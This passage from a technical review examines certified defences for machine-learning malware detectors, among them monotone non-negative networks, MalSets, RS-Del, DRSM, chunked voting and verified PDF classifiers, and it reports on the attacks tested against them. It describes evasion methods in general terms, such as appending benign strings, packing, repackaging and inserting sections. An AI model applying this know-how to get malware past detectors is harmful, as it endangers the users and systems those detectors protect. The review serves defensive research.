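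When an attacker adds content, some of the zeros in x become ones, and none of the ones become zeros. If x′ is the new list, then

s(x′) − s(x) = w₁(x′₁ − x₁) + … + wₙ(x′ₙ − xₙ) ≥ 0,

because every term is a product of two numbers that are zero or more. The sigmoid rises with s, so the probability of malware cannot fall either, and a file that the detector flags stays flagged.

The proof extends to a neural network one layer at a time. If every layer has non-negative weights and an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, then raising a layer's inputs never lowers its outputs. Those outputs are the next layer's inputs, so raising the network's inputs never lowers its final score.

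Suppose a toy detector has b = −2 and checks for three features: code that encrypts files (weight 2), code that deletes backups (weight 1.5) and a standard software licence text (weight −2.5, because legitimate programs usually have one). Ransomware with the first two features scores 2 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.5, which the sigmoid converts to an 82% probability of malware. If the attacker pastes in a licence text, the score falls to −1 and the probability to 27%, so the detector no longer flags the ransomware. In a non-negative version, the licence text has a weight of zero, so adding it doesn't change the score.

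The example also shows that the constraint can cause false positives. A legitimate backup tool may encrypt files, delete old backups and include a licence text. The first detector clears it because of the licence, but the non-negative detector gives it the same score as the ransomware and flags it.

For this certificate, S(x) is the set of all x′ in which no feature is lower than in x. The set has no radius, and the proof requires no sampling or extra computation when a file arrives. Every "malware" verdict has this certificate, so the detector's certified detection rate for malware equals its overall detection rate. "Harmless" verdicts have no such certificate, so an attacker who gets malware past the detector doesn't obtain a spoofed certificate, unlike attackers of certified image classifiers.

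Fleshman and colleagues write that a network qualifies if its final layer has non-negative inputs and non-negative weights. That condition is too weak. A hidden unit that computes max(0, 1 − a) never has a negative output, but its output falls from 1 to 0 when an attacker adds feature a, and the final score falls with it. Their own code avoids this problem by constraining every layer. Herzog and colleagues later constrained only the output layer of an Android malware detector, and a white-box additive attack still evaded it every time. *Mal2GCN* (2021) describes a malware detector made of two connected networks and reports full robustness to added benign code only when both networks had non-negative weights.

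### MalConv and the padding flaw

Fleshman and colleagues tested the constraint on MalConv, a neural network that classifies Windows programs from their raw bytes, and on a simpler model that checks for particular six-byte sequences. They trained on two million files and assumed a white-box attacker who could append an unused section of any size. The table shows their results. They measured accuracy and detection on ordinary files, and evasion on malicious files they had added content to.

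| Detector | Accuracy | Malware detected | Evasion by added content |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 89.4% | 88.8% | 0.6% |
| Byte sequences | 95.5% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Byte sequences, non-negative | 91.1% | 88.5% | 0% |

The 95.4% figure for ordinary MalConv understates its weakness. On the other 4.6% of files, the network's output was so close to 1 that the computer rounded it to exactly 1, so the gradient-based attack had no gradient to follow. Fleshman and colleagues note that a persistent attacker could easily have got around this.

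Under the theorem, the 0.6% for the non-negative version should have been zero. Fleshman and colleagues traced the evasions to MalConv's padding. The network needs inputs of a fixed length, about 2.1 million bytes, so it fills the space after a shorter file with a special padding value. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average than benign ones, so they had more padding, and the network learned to treat padding as a slight sign of malware. Appending content replaces some of the padding, so an attacker who only added bytes also removed evidence of malware from the input. This changed the verdict for a few small files in which the new section made up half of the final length, and random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones.

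The proof was correct, but it assumed that added content could only raise the network's inputs, and the padding broke that assumption. Fleshman and colleagues found the flaw only by investigating evasions that should have been impossible. They proposed forcing the network to represent padding as zeros so that it could never count as evidence.

The non-negative constraint lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points for MalConv and 4.4 for the byte-sequence model, mostly because the detectors missed more malware. Without any attack, the share that MalConv missed rose from 2.8% to 11.2%. Fleshman and colleagues consider this acceptable because antivirus companies would rather miss some malware than raise false alarms about their customers' legitimate programs. But the constrained version did not raise fewer false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged files that really were malicious, was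 90.8%, slightly below the ordinary version's 91.3%. A stronger reason to accept the loss is that the ordinary version catches almost nothing once attackers add content. Fleshman and colleagues also suggest running both versions and switching to the constrained one when there are signs of an attack.

The same constraint stopped additive attacks on spam filters, but on both email collections tested, it reduced accuracy more than it had for malware.

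### The 2019 evasion contest

In August 2019 the security company Endgame and two partners launched a public contest to evade malware detectors. Contestants received 50 working malicious Windows programs and white-box access to three detectors: MalConv, a non-negative MalConv, and LightGBM, a collection of decision trees that uses information such as a file's size, headers and imported functions. A contestant earned one point for each detector that a modified program evaded, up to 150, if the program still behaved as before when the organisers ran it in an isolated environment.

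About 70 people registered for the contest and 11 evaded at least one detector, according to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, an account by one of the organisers. William Fleshman, the lead author of the 2018 work on non-negative networks, won by being the first to reach all 150 points, and another contestant did so a few hours later. Contestants appended data, added whole sections (preferably from known benign files), or used packers, which compress or encrypt a program and unpack it when it runs. MRG Effitas adds that traditional antivirus signatures still caught most of the files that contestants had changed only by appending data. Keeping the malware working seems to have been much of the difficulty, since adding sections made some of the programs unusable.

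Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Security*, also evaded all three detectors with all 50 programs. They repackaged each malicious program inside a new, ordinary-looking file and added content from clean Windows programs. On average, the detectors were 92% confident that the originals were malware and 93% confident that the altered versions were clean. Some commercial antivirus products also missed the altered files.

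Before attacking the detectors, Ceschin and colleagues tested them on the programs and code libraries that come with a fresh copy of Windows, where any detection is a false alarm.

| Clean Windows files | MalConv | MalConv, non-negative | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 448 programs | 71.21% | 87.72% | 0.00% |
| 2,422 code libraries | 56.40% | 80.55% | 0.00% |

A detector with these error rates would be useless on a real computer. The ordinary MalConv also flagged most of the clean programs, so the non-negative constraint is not the only cause, but it did raise the error rates on both kinds of file. Contestants still got all 50 pieces of malware past the non-negative model, even though it came fairly close to flagging every clean Windows program.

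### Why added strings still worked

Repackaging a program does not contradict the monotonicity theorem, because it hides content that the detector would otherwise see. Adding text, however, should never help malware evade a monotone detector. Yet Ceschin and colleagues found that appending many text strings from clean programs to the malware significantly affected all three detectors, including the non-negative one.

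The security company CrowdStrike reports in *hardening neural networks against adversarial attack* that Fleshman's winning entry achieved 100% evasion with text appended to the files or inserted into them. CrowdStrike's later article, *Convolutional Neural Networks Are MALE Models for PE Malware* (2020), says that he chose strings typical of clean software, such as a Microsoft licence agreement, and that the attack worked because the model treated them as a sign that a file was clean. A monotone detector cannot treat any content this way.

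The most likely explanation is the contest model's output layer. Ceschin and colleagues describe MalConv as having a softmax output for each class and the non-negative model as having an identical structure. A softmax output requires two scores, m for malware and g for "goodware", and the probability of malware is

eᵐ/(eᵐ + eᵍ) = σ(m − g).

With non-negative weights, added content cannot lower m, but it can raise g, which the formula subtracts from m. For example, a malicious file with m = 3 and g = 1 gets an 88% probability of malware. If the attacker adds text that raises m to 3.5 and g to 6, the probability drops to about 8%.

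Fleshman and colleagues warned in 2018 that non-negative weights give no reason to expect protection when a network has a softmax output. They cite a proof by Chorowski and Zurada that any such network has an equivalent with unrestricted weights. Fleshman and colleagues' own malware detector had a single sigmoid output.

The contest's documentation supports this explanation. Endgame's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, the notes published with the contest code, states that the organisers trained the models with PyTorch's cross-entropy loss. That function normally applies softmax to one score per class, whereas a network with a single sigmoid output would normally use a different loss.

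There are two other possible causes. If the contest model lacked the fix for the padding flaw, adding any content could have removed some evidence of malware. The second possible cause, given in *Mal2GCN*, is MalConv's embedding layer, which converts each byte into eight numbers before the rest of the network processes it. Byte values have no natural order from harmless to harmful, and replacing one byte with another can lower some of these numbers. According to *Mal2GCN*, MalConv is therefore not monotone even if the embedding layer also has non-negative weights.

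For appended text, though, the embedding explanation seems to reduce to the padding flaw. MalConv reads a file in separate blocks of 500 bytes, and each of its filters keeps only its strongest response to any block. Appending text doesn't change the earlier blocks, so the filters respond to them as before. With a single non-negative output, appended text could lower the score only by replacing padding. Inserting text in the middle is different because it shifts the bytes after it, which changes which bytes share a block.

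The padding flaw also explains the results less well than softmax does. Fleshman and colleagues found that random bytes exploited the flaw as well as chosen bytes did. In the contest, random data mainly affected the ordinary MalConv, while strings from clean programs significantly affected all three detectors. This suggests that the non-negative model responded to the strings' content and not just their length, although Ceschin and colleagues did not match the random data and the strings for size.

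Neither Ceschin and colleagues nor the organisers explain how added content could fool a non-negative model. The softmax output may have been the cause, but nobody appears to have checked by retraining the contest model with a single sigmoid output and repeating the attacks. If it was the cause, the contest did not test the 2018 guarantee, because the model lacked a property that the proof requires.

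### When monotonicity is enough, and when a detector needs it

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state the theorem in a more general form that covers the whole route from the file to the verdict. They write P ≤ P′ if the attacker is able to turn program P into program P′. A feature extractor φ converts each program into a list of numbers, and a classifier f converts the list into a score. Their first result is that the detector is robust if it meets two conditions:

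- whenever P ≤ P′, no feature in φ(P′) is lower than in φ(P);
- f never decreases when a feature rises.

EMBER, a widely used set of features for Windows programs, does not meet the first condition because it includes histograms that record the share of a file's bytes or text characters that take each value. If one byte value makes up 300 of a file's 1,000 bytes, its share is 30%. An attacker who adds 2,000 other bytes cuts that share to 10% without removing anything. If a higher share raises the malware score, the score can fall even though f is monotone.

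Gimenez and colleagues showed this by running eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had correctly identified. They compared EMBER with 40 features chosen because an attacker without the source code would find them hard to reduce, such as the number of imported functions. The table gives the share of programs that were still detected after every attack. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

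| Detector | Chosen features: AUC | Chosen features: survived | EMBER: AUC | EMBER: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted decision trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

With EMBER features, the monotone detectors were less accurate than the ordinary ones and slightly easier to evade. With the chosen features, they withstood all eight attacks, as the theorem predicts, but their AUC was very poor. The ordinary neural network also withstood every attack on the chosen features, with a much higher AUC of 89.9%, so most of the robustness in this experiment came from the features. The proof for the monotone detectors also covers untested attacks, which might still fool the ordinary network.

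The second result of Gimenez and colleagues is a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one with suitable features. To reproduce a detector's verdicts, one feature is enough, equal to 1 if the detector flags a program and 0 if it does not. Because the detector is robust, the attacker's permitted changes cannot turn a 1 into a 0. A monotone classifier that outputs this feature therefore gives the same verdicts as the original detector.

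This shows that monotonicity need not reduce accuracy in principle. If a robust and accurate detector exists, so does an equally accurate monotone one. But the proof builds the new feature from the robust detector itself, so it doesn't help anyone find such a detector.

Gimenez and colleagues therefore try to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace one system function with an equivalent one. The count of the first function falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same, so the sum is safe to use in a monotone detector. Their system, ERDALT, learns combinations of this kind. On EMBER features it reached an AUC of 93.0%, and 96.0% of the malicious programs were still detected after every attack. ERDALT is provably robust only if the training examples include the effect of every change available to the attacker. Nobody can be sure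 of this in practice, so Gimenez and colleagues call it empirically robust and do not claim a certificate.

### MalSets

Monotone detectors have usually sacrificed a substantial part of their detection rate for their guarantee. Herzog and colleagues report that Incer and colleagues lost about 13% of their detection rate in 2018 and regarded this as a necessary trade-off for security. Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets, a detector for Android apps, to reduce that loss.

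MalSets treats an app as a set of text strings that list its permissions, the system functions it calls and similar facts. A neural network φ converts each string s into a list of numbers. MalSets then keeps only the highest value in each position, which is called max pooling:

rⱼ(S) = the largest φⱼ(s) for any string s in the app's set S.

If an attacker adds a set of strings A, the new value in position j is the larger of rⱼ(S) and rⱼ(A), so it cannot be lower than before. If the original app has the values (2, 0.5) and the added strings have (1, 3), the result is (2, 3). A final layer with non-negative weights converts these values into a score, so the score cannot fall either.

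Because φ processes each string separately, its weights can be positive or negative without affecting the proof. Only the last layer needs the constraint, whereas the older design applies it to every layer, which puts much tighter limits on what the network can learn.

MalSets can also use strings it never saw in training, because it starts from a general-purpose text encoder. Most earlier detectors check only for a fixed list of features, but 85% of the distinct strings in the test period did not occur in the training year.

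Herzog and colleagues used about 225,000 apps from Google Play. They trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from 30 later months, updating the detectors each month with 400 newly labelled apps. They simulated five additive attacks, ranging from random additions to a white-box attack. Each attack could add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps. In the table, F1 combines precision and the share of malware detected, and evasion is the share of detected malware that escaped detection after the white-box attack modified it.

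| Detector | Monotone | F1 without attack | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, a neural network | no | 37.5% | 100% |
| DeepDrebin, only output layer non-negative | no | 17.5% | 100% |
| DeepDrebin, all layers non-negative | yes | 13.1% | 0% |
| LightGBM, decision trees | no | 38.1% | 100% |
| MonoGBT, the method of Incer and colleagues | yes | 23.9% | 0% |
| MalSets without the constraint | no | 48.1% | 96.5% |
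| MalSets | yes | 38.4% | 0% |

No attack evaded any of the monotone detectors. This was guaranteed if the code was correct, because the simulated attacks only added features, and the proof shows that adding features cannot evade these detectors. The F1 scores are more informative. MalSets scores far higher than earlier monotone detectors and about the same as the ordinary DeepDrebin and LightGBM. Its F1 of 38.4% is still low, though, and is almost ten percentage points below that of the same model without the monotonicity constraint.

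Whether the guarantee is worth the lower F1 depends on how often attackers strike and how quickly the defender can respond. Herzog and colleagues also simulated an attacker who modified every malicious app while the defender kept labelling some of the modified apps and retraining on them. The F1 of MalSets stayed at 38.4%, while that of the unconstrained version fell from 48.1% to 36.7%, nearly as good as MalSets. It fell to 30.3% when the attacker also tried to keep the modified apps from being selected for labelling. If only some of the malware were modified, the unconstrained version might do better overall, but it would have no guarantee against future attacks.

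Monotone detectors also have a limit that training cannot remove. If a benign app has every feature of a malicious one plus some others, a monotone detector must give the benign app at least as high a score, so it can catch the malicious app only by also flagging the benign one. Herzog and colleagues find that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector checks for a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it uses every string.

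### Removal and obfuscation

The theorem does not cover an attacker who removes or hides the features that identify malware. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that both are feasible and treat them as out of scope. Fleshman and colleagues likewise exclude packing, although they note that real malware authors often use it.

They argue that a defence against additions is still valuable because it forces attackers to use harder methods. The added difficulty varies a great deal. Gimenez and colleagues point out that ready-made tools can add sections to a program automatically, whereas removing the list of functions that a program imports may require its source code, which criminals who rent malware may not have. But packing also hides much of a program's content, and packers are widely available. MRG Effitas calls them the leading way to evade static antivirus signatures. Ceschin and colleagues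 automated their repackaging and applied it to all 50 contest programs, so a determined attacker may not find it much harder than adding text.

Defenders usually respond to packing with dynamic analysis, which means running the program in an isolated environment and recording what it does. A packed program has to unpack itself before doing harm, so its behaviour may reveal what the file concealed. Fleshman and colleagues suggest that a monotone detector could also use these records. But some malware checks whether it is running in a test environment and behaves harmlessly if it is. The records then contain no harmful actions, and a guarantee about added features does not help.

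## Malware detectors certified against limited edits

A monotone detector's certificate covers any amount of added content, but not content that the attacker removes or replaces. Other certificates cover all three kinds of edit, but only if the attacker makes few edits or keeps them within a small part of the file.

### How to measure a change to a file

Pixel distance suits images because pixel values are quantities, so 117 is slightly brighter than 116. In a Windows program, the same two byte values can be opposite instructions, "jump if not equal" and "jump if equal". Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023), in *Towards a Practical Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors*, point out that byte values are categories and that files vary in length, so the Gaussian noise used in ordinary smoothing doesn't work for programs. Comparing two files position by position is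 also misleading, because an attacker who inserts one byte at the start of a program shifts every later byte by one, which changes the value at most positions.

Edit distance avoids both problems. It is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into another, so the inserted byte counts as a distance of 1. Some certificates instead assume the attacker can write in only one contiguous block of bytes, and cover any change inside it. PDF documents are structured as trees, so a certificate for them can cover any insertions or deletions within a given number of branches.

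### RS-Del: voting on copies with bytes deleted

In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) adapted randomized smoothing to edit distance. Their detector makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy with a fixed probability q, classifies the shortened copies and takes a vote. They used MalConv, trained on shortened files, as the classifier. At q = 99.5%, which they consider a good compromise, a one-megabyte program shrinks to about 5,000 bytes.

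Deleting bytes is enough to certify the detector against insertions and substitutions too. Suppose an attacker substitutes r bytes. A random copy loses all r of them with probability qʳ, and what remains could equally have come from the original file. The attacker can therefore influence at most a share 1 − qʳ of the copies. If a share μ of the original file's copies received the verdict "malware", at least μ − (1 − qʳ) of the altered file's copies must still receive it. The majority holds as long as this is above one half, which gives a certified radius of

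r = log(1.5 − μ) / log q,

rounded down. Huang and colleagues proved that the same radius holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. With q = 99.5% and 128 edits, qʳ is about 0.53. If 99% of the original's copies were classified as malware, at least 51.6% of the altered file's copies will be too, and the certificate holds. With 97%, the guaranteed share is only 49.6%, and there is no certificate for 128 bytes.

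Under the formula, even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than 138 bytes at q = 99.5%. The table compares this maximum with the results on Sleipnir2, a set of Windows programs from public sources.

| Share of bytes deleted | Highest possible radius | Median certified radius | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no certificate | no certificate | 98.9% |
| 90% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes | 97.1% |
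| 99% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 bytes | 137 bytes | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 bytes | 688 bytes | 83.7% |

The typical file already gets almost the largest certified radius the formula allows, so a better classifier would hardly increase it. A larger radius requires deleting more bytes, and accuracy drops sharply at 99.9% deletion. To certify 10,000 bytes by simple majority, the detector would have to delete 99.993% of every copy, leaving about 70 bytes of a one-megabyte program.

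RS-Del's best-known result is a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes, also on Sleipnir2. The method did worse on VTFeed, a collection from the file-scanning service VirusTotal, where deleting 99% of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9% and gave a median certified radius of 68 bytes.

Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, object that 128 bytes is far too few, because the leading attacks usually change thousands. Huang and colleagues defend small radii using YARA, a tool that flags files containing patterns analysts have listed. They ran the security company Nextron's YARA rules on a sample of programs and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker could thus evade most of these rules with a change small enough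 that RS-Del might cover it. Huang and colleagues also argue that attackers who alter a program step by step want to take as few steps as possible.

The YARA example shows that small edits are a real threat, but attackers can also make larger ones. Adding a section with thousands of bytes takes one step and doesn't affect how the program runs, so an attacker who knows the certified radius would exceed it.

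Huang and colleagues can increase the radius for malware by flagging a file even when fewer than half of its copies look malicious. This gave them a median radius of 582 bytes for malicious programs at the same accuracy. By their formula, a radius that large requires a threshold of only about 5% of copies. A low threshold suits a malware detector because few attackers want a harmless program flagged, but 582 bytes is still far less than the thousands that Gibert and colleagues consider.

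*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a successor to RS-Del, varies the deletion rate with the input. On language tasks, it increased the median number of texts that a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This is a modest gain when measured in edits, because the number of possible texts or files grows enormously with every edit. RS-Del's 128-byte certificate for a 10-kilobyte file covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ files. At that rate, 30 orders of magnitude correspond to about six more edits.

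### DRSM: voting over separate windows

*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) certifies a detector against much longer changes, provided they are all in one place. DRSM cuts or pads every file to two megabytes, divides it into n windows of equal length and classifies each window separately with MalConv. The file gets the majority label, and a tie counts as malware. The method uses no random sampling, so its certificates are deterministic.

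A block of p bytes can touch at most

Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1

windows of length w, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In the worst case, every window it touches switches from malware to harmless, which lowers one count and raises the other. A "malware" verdict is therefore certain to survive if

(malware votes) ≥ (harmless votes) + 2Δ.

Suppose DRSM divides a file into 20 windows of about 100 kilobytes and the vote is 13 to 7 for malware. Changes to two windows can shift the vote to 11–9 at worst, and changes to three can shift it to a 10–10 tie, which still counts as malware. Changes to four windows can produce a 9–11 vote and flip the verdict. A block two windows long touches at most three windows, so the certificate covers any replacement of about 200,000 adjacent bytes. It doesn't cover an attacker who changes a single byte in each of four windows. RS-Del, by contrast, can certify a file against changes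 to a few scattered bytes but not to a long block.

The table gives the results for DRSM with different numbers of windows. The certified accuracy is for blocks up to one window long.

| Windows | Longest block covered | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.18% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.79% | 40.85% |
| 12 | 171 KB | 95.88% | 46.21% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.17% |
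| 20 | 102 KB | 91.15% | 52.68% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.24% | 53.97% |

Saha and colleagues emphasise DRSM's ordinary accuracy of 98.18%, close to plain MalConv's 98.61%, and its certified accuracy of up to 53.97%, but no single version achieves both. With four windows, DRSM can certify a malicious file only if all four votes agree, and it can never certify a harmless one, because ties go to malware. With more windows, each contains less evidence, so more of the votes are wrong.

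Saha and colleagues also tested DRSM against nine published attacks, using 200 malicious files that each detector had originally caught. They class four of the attacks as changes to one block, which is their threat model, and three as changes to several blocks. The other two rewrite or move instructions throughout the program, which is well outside that threat model.

DRSM resisted all three kinds of attack better than MalConv. Appending bytes evaded MalConv on 82.5% of the files, but DRSM on 10% with four windows and 7% with eight. Moving instructions around evaded MalConv on 89.5% and DRSM on between 1% and 42%, depending on the number of windows. With 16 or more windows, none of the white-box attacks succeeded on more than about 5% of the files. Saha and colleagues suggest that scattered changes have less effect because the windows divide them up, so no single vote is based on all of them.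 These results don't rely on the proof, so a new attack might do better.

Huang and colleagues question the threat model, writing that research on malware evasion seldom assumes a single block and that many published attacks break the assumption. Insertions are also a problem because the proof assumes that bytes outside the block stay where they are. Inserting content near the start of a program shifts everything after it and can alter every window. One of the four attacks that Saha and colleagues count as fully within their threat model has this effect because it extends the file's header.

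### Keeping inserted sections apart

Gibert and colleagues found a simple way to certify against insertions. They pad the end of each header and section with zeros until it fills a whole number of chunks, then divide the file into chunks of 512 to 4,096 bytes. A section inserted by an attacker occupies its own chunks, so the original chunks keep their contents and their votes.

An inserted chunk can add a vote for "harmless" but cannot remove one for "malware", so the required lead is only Δ instead of 2Δ. If the vote is 13 to 7 for "malware", an attacker who adds six chunks can at most tie it.

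This lead seems to be one vote too small when an attacker extends an existing section. The first new bytes replace the zeros in that section's last chunk, which can switch the chunk's vote and reduce the lead by two. Suppose the vote is 3 to 1 and the attacker adds exactly one chunk's worth of bytes, split between a partly filled chunk and a new one. The formula gives Δ = 2 and certifies the verdict, but the vote could become 2 to 3. Requiring a lead one vote larger would repair the proof and, with hundreds of chunks per file, would make little difference to the results.

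The table gives the certified accuracy of their MalConv version with 512-byte chunks, which had an ordinary accuracy of 96.1%.

| Size of change, relative to the file | Replacing one block | Inserting content |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | not applicable | 43.1% |
| 100% | not applicable | 0% |

These are by far the largest changes that any of these certificates cover. For a 500-kilobyte program, a 10% insertion is 50,000 bytes, well above the size of the attacks that RS-Del fails to cover. But a malware author can double the size of a file without much difficulty, and this gives them control of half the votes, which is enough to defeat any majority vote. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this as a key vulnerability, and in their tests detection fell considerably once the added content was as large as the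 original.

The chunks worked well against smaller attacks. Gibert and colleagues attacked 500 malicious programs, using only the detector's scores to guide the changes. After they inserted 4,096 bytes between the headers and the first section, plain MalConv detected 35.6% of the programs and the chunk version detected 96.6%. When they combined several kinds of insertion, plain MalConv detected 33.0% and the chunk version detected 85.2%, and 81.6% were certified. The advantage was less consistent for another network, MalConvGCT. After an attack that inserted sections from legitimate software, its plain version detected 93.8% and its chunk version detected 93.0%.

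Their comparison with RS-Del is less informative. They report that their copy of RS-Del, also based on MalConv, detected only 73.8% of programs after the attacker had added 10,000 bytes. But their copy deleted 3% of the bytes, whereas Huang and colleagues deleted between 90% and 99.9%. The 3% setting may come from confusing the share deleted with the share kept, since one of the original settings deletes 97%. At a 3% deletion rate, RS-Del's formula gives a certified radius of zero even for a unanimous vote, so the test is weak evidence about the certified detector.

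Gibert and colleagues left out the non-negative MalConv used in the 2019 evasion contest, calling it faulty because its makers had trained it with a softmax output. Their assessment supports the view that the contest never tested the monotonicity theorem.

### Verified properties for PDF files

Malicious PDF files usually contain a script or other object that exploits a flaw in the program that opens them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, built detectors with guarantees about edits to the tree of objects inside the file. In their data, the root of the tree has 42 branches, including ones for the pages, the metadata and the actions to perform on opening. They defined the distance between two PDFs as the number of these branches that differ. Inserting a thousand harmless pages moves a PDF a distance of 1, because all the pages belong to one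 branch.

The detector receives 3,514 features, each of which is 1 if a particular path exists in the tree and 0 if it does not. Insertions can only turn zeros into ones, and deletions can only do the reverse. An attacker who may insert anything into the pages branch controls up to 1,195 features, which allows up to 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations. Chen and colleagues bound the detector's output over all of these combinations with a refined form of interval bound propagation. The refined form gives tighter bounds because it tracks values that depend on the same input. Like Gowal and colleagues, they also train the network on its worst case.

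The detectors were trained and tested on Contagio, a collection of about 19,000 PDFs. The table gives the share of malicious test files that each detector provably flags after any change of the stated kind. "Verified, one branch" is a network trained to withstand any insertion or deletion within one branch. The network in the last row was also trained to withstand unlimited insertions.

| Detector | False alarms | Deletion, 1 branch | Deletion, 2 branches | Insertion, 1 branch | Insertion, all branches |
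|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.3% | 49.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotone, 100 trees | 1.78% | 7.7% | 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Verified, one branch | 0.56% | 99.7% | 85.3% | 91.9% | 0% |
| Verified, one branch and unlimited insertion | 1.89% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 89.0% |

The one-branch network was 99.74% accurate on ordinary files. Its false alarm rate was eight times that of the ordinary network, though still low. Extending the guarantee to unlimited insertions more than tripled that rate, for the same reason that monotone detectors raise false alarms. The monotone detector had almost no protection against deletions. The network in the last row shows that one detector can have both kinds of guarantee.

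### Attackers who exceed the limits

Real attackers don't have to stay within one branch. Chen and colleagues argue that the guarantees are still useful because an attacker who must find a more complicated change has to search longer. They tested this with an automated search that inserts, deletes and replaces objects at random, keeps the most promising versions, and checks in an isolated environment that the file is still malicious. The search used the detector's scores but no knowledge of the defence. It eventually evaded all four detectors below on every one of about 500 files.

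| Detector | Fewest features changed in any evasion | Features changed to evade on every file |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 49 | 133 |
| Network trained on sample attacks | 39 | 252 |
| Ensemble | 134 | 300 |
| Verified, one branch | 159 | 475 |

Evading the verified network required changes 3.6 times as large as evading the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues also counted individual insertions, deletions and replacements, and found that the attacker needed up to 21 times as many against the verified network as against the other detectors. Its advantage over the ensemble was much smaller, since the attacker had to change 475 features to evade the verified network and 300 to evade the ensemble. The ensemble deletes each branch in turn and flags the file if any shortened version looks malicious, so it is also provably protected against one-branch changes. It had fewer false alarms (0.26%)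 than the verified network.

Chen and colleagues then designed a separate attack for each of the strongest detectors. Moving the exploit to a different place in the tree evaded the monotone detector on every file, changing at most 10 features. The attack on the one-branch verified network spread its changes over many branches and never succeeded with fewer than 263 changed features. The paper reports a tenfold difference, though it appears larger from these figures. The difference was 3.7-fold when counted in operations such as insertions and deletions. The attack on the network also needed fewer operations than the search that ignored the defence, so part of the earlier difficulty came from the attacker not taking the defence into account.

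The network with the additional guarantee against unlimited insertions was the hardest to evade. After three weeks, the attack tailored to it had succeeded on 56% of the files and had stopped making progress.

These results support the claim that a small certificate can make evasion take more effort, but how much this matters depends on how much is needed. The general search took between three days and two weeks per detector on a desktop computer running 32 virtual machines. Even two weeks for 500 files is only about 40 minutes per file, which would hardly discourage a criminal group. However, a real attacker might have to submit each attempt to someone else's detector, which could attract attention.

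Making malicious PDFs harder to disguise is worth little if attackers can easily insert malicious objects into harmless PDFs instead. Chen and colleagues tested 250 files made this way. The one-branch network and the ordinary network missed all of them, while the network with the extra insertion guarantee detected 50.8% and the monotone detector 48.8%.

The extra effort required of attackers is also an experimental finding, not a guarantee, since an easier attack may exist. A defender who relies on it still has to test the detector against adaptive adversaries.

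### Recent tests

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors trained on the same roughly 600,000 programs. The detectors included versions of four neural networks that used RS-Del, DRSM's windows or the fixed chunks of Gibert and colleagues. The attacks ranged from rewriting part of the header to inserting megabytes of content from legitimate programs. The table gives each detector's robustness score (from 0 to 1), which is its average detection rate over changes of increasing size.

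| Network | Ordinary version | RS-Del | DRSM windows | Fixed chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The certified methods made two of the networks less robust and two more robust, though AvastStyleConv's ordinary version was a poor detector even without an attack. Ponte and colleagues conclude that "methods claimed as robust are not really effective against content-injection attacks". They attribute this to each vote being based on a small part of the file, which lets injected legitimate content decide many votes by itself. BBDnn scored high partly because it examines only the first 100 kilobytes of a program and so misses much of what the attacker adds. The highest score, 0.80, went to a set of decision trees that uses features chosen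 by experts and has no certificate.

None of this contradicts the proofs. The score includes changes of up to several megabytes, which is larger than most programs, and no majority vote is certified against changes that large. This also explains why the chunks did so well in the 2024 tests, which used smaller insertions, and so badly here. Ponte and colleagues did not measure certified accuracy, because RS-Del would have needed about 4,000 copies of every file. Attacking the certified detectors directly was also impractical, so they reused files designed to fool other models. That should have favoured the certified detectors, so an adaptive adversary might well lower their scores further.

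Sampling also slows detection. Based on the benchmark's speed scores, MalConv took about 1.7 seconds per program on an ordinary processor when using RS-Del with 100 copies, compared with about 0.02 seconds without it. DRSM, which uses windows, was as fast as plain MalConv.

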